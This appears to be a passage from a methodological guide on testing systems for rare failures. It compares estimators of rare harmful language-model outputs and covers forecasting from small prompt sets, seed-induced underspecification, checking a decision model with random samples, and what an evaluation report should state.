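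Both methods have to find at least one input that produces the target. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations and can give an estimate without finding any. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and record the activations just before it turns them into scores for each token.
2. Find the smallest change from the average activations, relative to how much they normally vary, that would make the target win.
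3. Split each recorded set of activations into the part that lies in that direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets, and calculate the share for which the target wins.

Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one of every 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target wins once in 100 million inputs, so the sample almost certainly contains no wins. But the sample contains about 6.6 unusual values of each part. Combining them gives about 43 wins among the 4.3 billion artificial sets, which matches the true rate of one in 100 million. If the two parts tend to be unusual together, the true rate is higher and QLD's estimate is too low.

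Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simpler comparison method. It records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates the chance of a gap of zero.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the true probability. An estimate ten times too high received a penalty of 1.4 points, and one ten times too low received 6.7. The table shows the average penalties, so lower is better. The first row shows the result of using the same well-chosen estimate for every token, which is about the best random sampling could achieve here.

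| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | **1.37** | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | **1.65** | **1.48** |

Importance sampling won at every size. MHIS did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because searching for an example is sometimes hopeless. They describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

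### What a different scoring rule changes

The scores in that table depend on a correction that a real evaluator couldn't make, because it requires true probabilities that the evaluator doesn't have. The importance sampling methods often found no example and estimated zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

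Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. If r is the true probability and e the estimate, the cost in their scoring rule is

∫ (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = e.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high, and at α = 2, nearly five times as much. Scaling the penalties then makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare outputs.

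They also added their own method, GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. It fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and starts with 2,000 sets of activations. In each round it keeps the roughly 40% that come closest to producing the target output, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and varies the copies at random in ways that fit the distribution. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

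The table shows the average costs for the four-layer model.

| Method | Errors in both directions cost the same (α = 1.5) | Low estimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 47 | **857** |
| GA-AMLS | **28** | 4,547 |

The importance sampling methods came last by both measures, mainly because some of their estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in QLD that had made its results worse. QLD did best at α = 2 because its estimates tend to be too high, an error which that rule penalizes less than estimates that are too low. An evaluator deciding whether a catastrophic output is rare enough might prefer QLD for that reason, and should take a zero from importance sampling to mean that the search found no such outputs.

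The advantage of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table. For an output with a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the probability treated as the true value has a standard error of nearly 50%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable cases, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently, especially on the two-layer model, although it kept its lead on rare outputs with enough examples to measure. GA-AMLS was also slow, taking about 408 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

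The method's estimates depend heavily on the fitted distribution. In a check on 12 tokens for random strings of hexadecimal characters, fitting a bell curve gave estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the tokens, compared with one token when the fitted distribution allowed more extreme values. As with steering, some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any real text.

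Both studies used tiny models, text made of independently chosen tokens, and single-token outputs. Neither shows which method would work best for a harmful conversation with a current chatbot.

### Forecasting from a small sample of prompts

Angell and colleagues also found that even a harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts.

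Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the risk from untested prompts using how the probability of an unwanted behaviour varies between prompts. They measured this probability, p, for each prompt in a small evaluation set. Using only the prompts with the highest values, they then fitted a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the share of prompts whose probability exceeds p. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution statisticians use for extreme values.

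Suppose one prompt in ten has a probability p of at least 1 in a million of producing the behaviour in a single reply, and one prompt in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two points, prompts become 100 times rarer and −ln p halves, from 13.8 to 6.9. If −ln p keeps halving each time prompts become 100 times rarer, it will fall to about 2.4 for one prompt in a million, which makes p about 9%. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably not show the behaviour at all.

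Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method with fitting a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The log-normal forecasts were moderately too low for the worst prompt. They were much further off for the share of prompts above a high threshold, because a small error in the extreme values greatly changes how many prompts exceed it. The Gumbel-tail method predicted that share well even when no prompt in the evaluation set had crossed the threshold.

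A forecast like this still assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. If a group of users discovers a trick missing from the evaluation set, the forecast will not account for it.

### Calculating the rate from the weights

ARC has also tried to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. For example, consider a single neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output can be calculated as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would instead give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.006.

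*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks of a simple type, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations in each layer from that of the layer before. It describes each distribution using averages, the extent to which pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Keeping more of these numbers makes the answer more accurate but the calculation longer.

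For a network with n neurons in each layer, random sampling needs computing time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and certain smooth activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computing, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, for which sampling is least accurate.

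These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates relationships between neurons that the approximations may not capture, and the method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. The method also requires an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for a board game or a physics simulation but not for the claims an insurer receives.

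## Checking the decision model and deciding when to stop

Targeted tests are only as good as the decision model used to choose them. If an evaluator believes that a loan program ignores the length of the loan, one test seems enough to cover all ten loan-term bands. If that belief is wrong, the tests may include only cases where the program behaves as expected, and passing them will be much weaker evidence than it appears.

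An evaluator can guard against this as follows:

1. Write down the decision model, and the decision it predicts for each test, before running any of them. Someone who sees the result first can usually find a way to make the model fit it.
2. Run the targeted tests and revise the model if a prediction is wrong.
3. Draw a random check sample from the operational distribution and compare each decision with its prediction.
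4. Treat every wrong prediction as evidence against the model, even if the system decided correctly. The only exception is a fault in the test itself, such as a broken sensor or a mistyped application.
5. Revise the model to explain the wrong prediction, and test the cells that the revision affects.
6. Draw a fresh random sample. The old one can't confirm the revised model, because the evaluator has just adjusted the model to fit it.

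Porter and colleagues recommend a similar cycle. For dangerous systems, they would run the early rounds in a simulator until the results justify limited live trials. Each live trial then checks both the decision model and the simulator.

### Unpredicted behaviour and severe failures

Porter and colleagues give a practical reason for counting a correct decision against the model, even though the purpose of testing is to find out whether the system decides well. People can plan around behaviour that is bad but predictable. A bank that knows its program misreads handwritten payslips can send those to a loan officer. If the program misreads some payslips and nobody can tell which, the bank has to check them all. Porter and colleagues conclude that unpredictable behaviour may cause more trouble in the long run than bad behaviour that people can explain.

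Porter and colleagues' argument holds only when someone can act on the prediction in time, because a predictable failure can still be terrible. Anyone can predict that a landmine will kill a civilian as readily as a soldier, but only people who know where the mine is can use that prediction to avoid it.

The evaluator needs to consider both predictability and severity. A severe failure that the model predicted still calls for a repair or a restriction on use, and a harmless surprise still means that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on at most a share d of decisions, and the worst possible decision costs L, then unpredicted decisions cost on average no more than

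d × L

per decision. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank at most £20,000. A limit of 1% on wrong predictions still allows an average loss of £200 per application. To bring that down to £2, the evaluator needs a limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 random checks without a wrong prediction. The cost of the bad decisions that the model did predict comes on top of this.

### What 300 matching predictions show

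Suppose the evaluator knows that the loan program's special rule depends on the income band, the account band and the channel. Eight tests cover every combination of the three conditions, and all eight decisions match the predictions. The evaluator then runs 300 random applications, and those decisions match too. By the rule of three, the decision model is wrong on fewer than about 1% of applications, with 95% confidence.

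But suppose the program also reads a fourth field. It declines an application that meets all three conditions if the loan term is in the shortest band. If all applications are equally likely, one in 1,000 meets the three conditions and a tenth of those have the shortest term, so the model is wrong on 1 application in 10,000. The chance that 300 random checks include at least one of these is

1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%.

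There is a 74% chance that the sample contains no application that meets the three conditions. The sample mostly checks the ordinary lending rule.

The bank's policy is to decline all such applications, so the program happens to be right when the term is short. An evaluator who recorded only whether each decision was correct would count this as a success and miss that the model lacks a field.

There are better ways to find the missing field than drawing 300 random applications:

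- Read the code, where the condition is visible. This doesn't work for a neural network.
- Vary the fields that the program supposedly ignores. The evaluator starts with an application that meets the three conditions and changes each of the other seven fields to each of its nine other levels. This takes 63 tests and is certain to reveal the effect of the loan term. If a hidden condition depends on two of these fields at once, the evaluator may also have to change them in pairs, which takes another 1,701 tests.
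- Ask a colleague to build a second decision model from different evidence, without seeing the first. A computer can compare the two models' predictions on many applications, and the evaluator tests the ones on which they differ. This fails if both models omit the same field, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

More random checks would also work if they are fast and cheap. Checking whether a decision matches a prediction doesn't require judging whether the decision was right, so a computer can do it if the decision model is a program. At a thousand applications a second, 30,000 checks take half a minute and have a 95% chance of exposing the fourth field. The limit of 300 matters when each query is slow or expensive, or when the developer rations them.

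Sometimes the evaluator has several candidate models and must find out which is right. Porter and colleagues note that a test on which rival models agree may not help much, and they mention Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as one basis for choosing test points. With four equally plausible models, a test that splits them two-to-two between "approve" and "decline" provides one bit of information. A three-to-one split provides 0.81 bits on average, and a test on which all four agree provides none. Two well-chosen tests can therefore be enough to single out one model, but that model could still be wrong if the right one was not among the four.

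### Different models that fit the same tests

Even a large number of ordinary tests may leave several decision models standing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days the person stays infectious. The early data reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the share of people infected at the peak is

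1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is about 30% for the ten-day infection and less than 5% for the two-day one. Someone who tested the two versions against the early data would find both equally good.

The same can happen when a developer trains a network. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. All 50 classified about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly. But when the researchers heavily pixelated the photographs, the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy rose from about 0.1 percentage points to 2.4. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

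Pairs of these networks disagreed on average on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual settings. A fairer comparison uses only ordinary photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and on those the networks disagreed about 25% of the time. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because networks that are wrong on three-quarters of the photographs can disagree in many more ways.

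D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease, and the versions differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. They also made 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. All the versions' ratings agreed closely with people's, but the correlation between the gender a version associated with a job and the share of women who do that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Testers would therefore learn little about one version from a matched test for gender bias on another.

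Some shortcuts are more stable because using them improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks gave information that the rest of the picture didn't, so any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to use them. An evaluator can expect such a shortcut to return after retraining unless the data change.

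Choosing models by stricter standards doesn't necessarily make their decisions more consistent. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), researchers trained 1,000 models on German credit data with different seeds. One set of performance requirements left 121 models, and a stricter set left six. More of the 200 people in the test set received less consistent decisions from the six than from the 121.

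An evaluator who can retrain a system can look for this problem directly. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends training many models with different seeds, settings and resampled data, then keeping the accurate ones. The inputs on which these models disagree are good candidates for targeted tests, because the training data did not determine how to decide them. But the models may all use the same shortcut if it works on the training data, and comparing them would not reveal it.

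### Whether inside access settles the matter

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether a network's internals reveal which rule it will follow on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A network could succeed on the training data by checking that the brackets were properly nested, as in "(())", or by checking only that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. All were at least 99% accurate on new strings like those in training. But on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule.

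A few networks checked only the first bracket. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. This is evidence against Porter and colleagues' assumption that a learned system that surprises its testers has probably processed every situation in the same way. These networks switched methods, so a decision model could be right for every familiar input and wrong for the rest.

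Inspecting the internals did help, because networks whose attention patterns tracked the nesting of familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues disabled these attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on unfamiliar strings was often large. An evaluator who disables part of a network and sees no change on ordinary inputs therefore can't conclude that the part is irrelevant.

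The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, and one test with "))((" would have distinguished the nesting rule from the counting rule. In practice, it is hard to know that such a test is needed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) checks whether a language model uses the same mechanism on new inputs as on familiar ones. Li and colleagues report that it found internal features with a causal role predicted errors better than features without one, so experiments on a model's internals can also be informative.

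Even complete access may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a simple logical function. Several incompatible explanations passed the field's usual tests perfectly. This matters less for choosing test cases than for understanding the network, because two explanations that predict the same decision on every input lead to the same tests. The evaluator has to choose between explanations only if they predict different decisions on some input.

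Differences between seeds may also be smaller for language models trained from scratch on large amounts of text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs across five model sizes and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so an evaluator should still expect the most variation on unusual inputs.

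### Changes that make earlier tests obsolete

If a new random seed can change how a system treats unfamiliar inputs, retraining it produces a new system, even if the data and accuracy stay the same. Other changes affect only some of the earlier results.

| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer edits one rule | Results for inputs that never reach the rule | Every cell that reaches it, and both sides of its cuts |
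| The developer retrains the model, with or without new data | Nothing for certain | Matched pairs, earlier failures and a fresh random sample |
| The developer adds a filter to a chatbot | Results for the model without the filter | The whole system, especially inputs close to what the filter blocks |
| The developer changes the system prompt | Nothing for certain, because the prompt is part of every input | The same as after retraining |
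| Different customers start using the system | Decisions on individual inputs | A random sample from the new customers |

Even a prompt change that looks trivial matters, because rewording strongly affected the risk of harmful replies in Angell and colleagues' experiments. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes continuous testing among its methods.

If the old version is still available, the evaluator can run the same random inputs through both versions and count the differences. This needs no oracle. The new version can be wrong on an input only if the old one was also wrong or the two differ, so

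θ_new ≤ θ_old + d,

where θ is each version's failure rate and d is now the share of inputs on which the versions differ. Suppose 1,000 clean tests showed that the old version fails on less than 0.3% of inputs, and the two versions agree on 3,000 new random inputs. Then d is below 0.1%, and the new version fails on less than 0.4%. The confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either limit could be wrong. The calculation assumes that the system always gives the same decision on the same input.

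### Dividing the budget

The evaluator can first reserve enough test cases for the random checks, because the number needed depends only on the claim they have to support, and then use the remaining cases for targeted tests.

The budget should allow for a second sample in case the first contains a wrong prediction. But a second sample gives a bad model another chance to pass. A model that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random checks, and nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two such samples. To keep the total chance at 5%, each sample must be large enough that such a model would pass it only 2.5% of the time. Solving 0.99^n = 0.025 and rounding up gives 368 checks per sample.

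Suppose the bank allows 1,000 test applications. Two samples of 368 leave 264 for targeted tests. The evaluator could use eight for the special rule's conditions, 63 for the fields that the program supposedly ignores, and 193 for other cells and cuts. If 264 targeted tests are too few, a limit of 2% requires only 183 checks per sample and leaves 634.

The evaluator should run the targeted tests first, because they are likely to change the decision model and the random sample is needed to check the final version. If nothing in the first random sample contradicts the model, the evaluator can use the other 368 applications for more targeted tests. But if one of those tests contradicts the model, no applications will be left to check a revision.

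The loan officer's time has a separate budget. Judging 368 decisions at five minutes each takes about 31 hours. This may be worthwhile because the same sample, once judged, also gives a limit on the program's failure rate.

### When to stop

The evaluator can stop when all of these are true:

- The targeted tests cover every cell in which a wrong decision could be severe.
- The current decision model has correctly predicted every decision in a complete random sample that played no part in building it.
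- The limit on wrong predictions, multiplied by the worst possible loss, is acceptable to the people who will rely on the system.

The evaluator should fix the sample size in advance and finish the sample even if an early prediction is wrong, because later predictions may show what the model is missing. If the budget runs out before all the conditions are met, the evaluator can report a weaker claim or recommend using the system only in the cells where the predictions held.

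How exact the model has to be depends on its use. Porter and colleagues note that a tester who extrapolates from results needs a different model from a soldier who must decide quickly whether a system is safe to use. They also prefer estimating the model's reliability under each condition to giving it a single pass or fail. If a sample of 368 applications includes only ten from phone customers, it provides very little evidence about the model's reliability for phone customers, even if every prediction was right.

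### What to report

Readers can judge a test result only if they know how the evaluator chose the tests. The table shows what a report should state, using the loan program with a fourth field as the example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The version tested | The program as of 1 March, before any later change to its rules |
| Access | 1,000 queries and the lending policy, but no code |
| Decision model | The predicted rules and cuts, with the evidence for each |
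| Selection rule | 264 targeted tests, chosen by cell and cut, and 368 applications drawn at random from last year's records |
| Untested cells | Joint applications, which the test system could not accept |
| Failed predictions | One, in a targeted test: the program declined an application because of its short loan term, and the evaluator added the loan term to the model |
| Result | All 368 random decisions matched the revised model, so it is wrong on less than 1% of applications like last year's |

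The evaluator should list every random sample drawn and every failed prediction, even after correcting the model. An evaluator who drew ten samples of 300 applications and reported only an error-free one would have about a 40% chance of passing a model that is wrong on 1% of applications. If an automated auditor reported faults, the evaluator should also state how many a separate check confirmed, because most of the checkable reports in the clinical audit failed that check.
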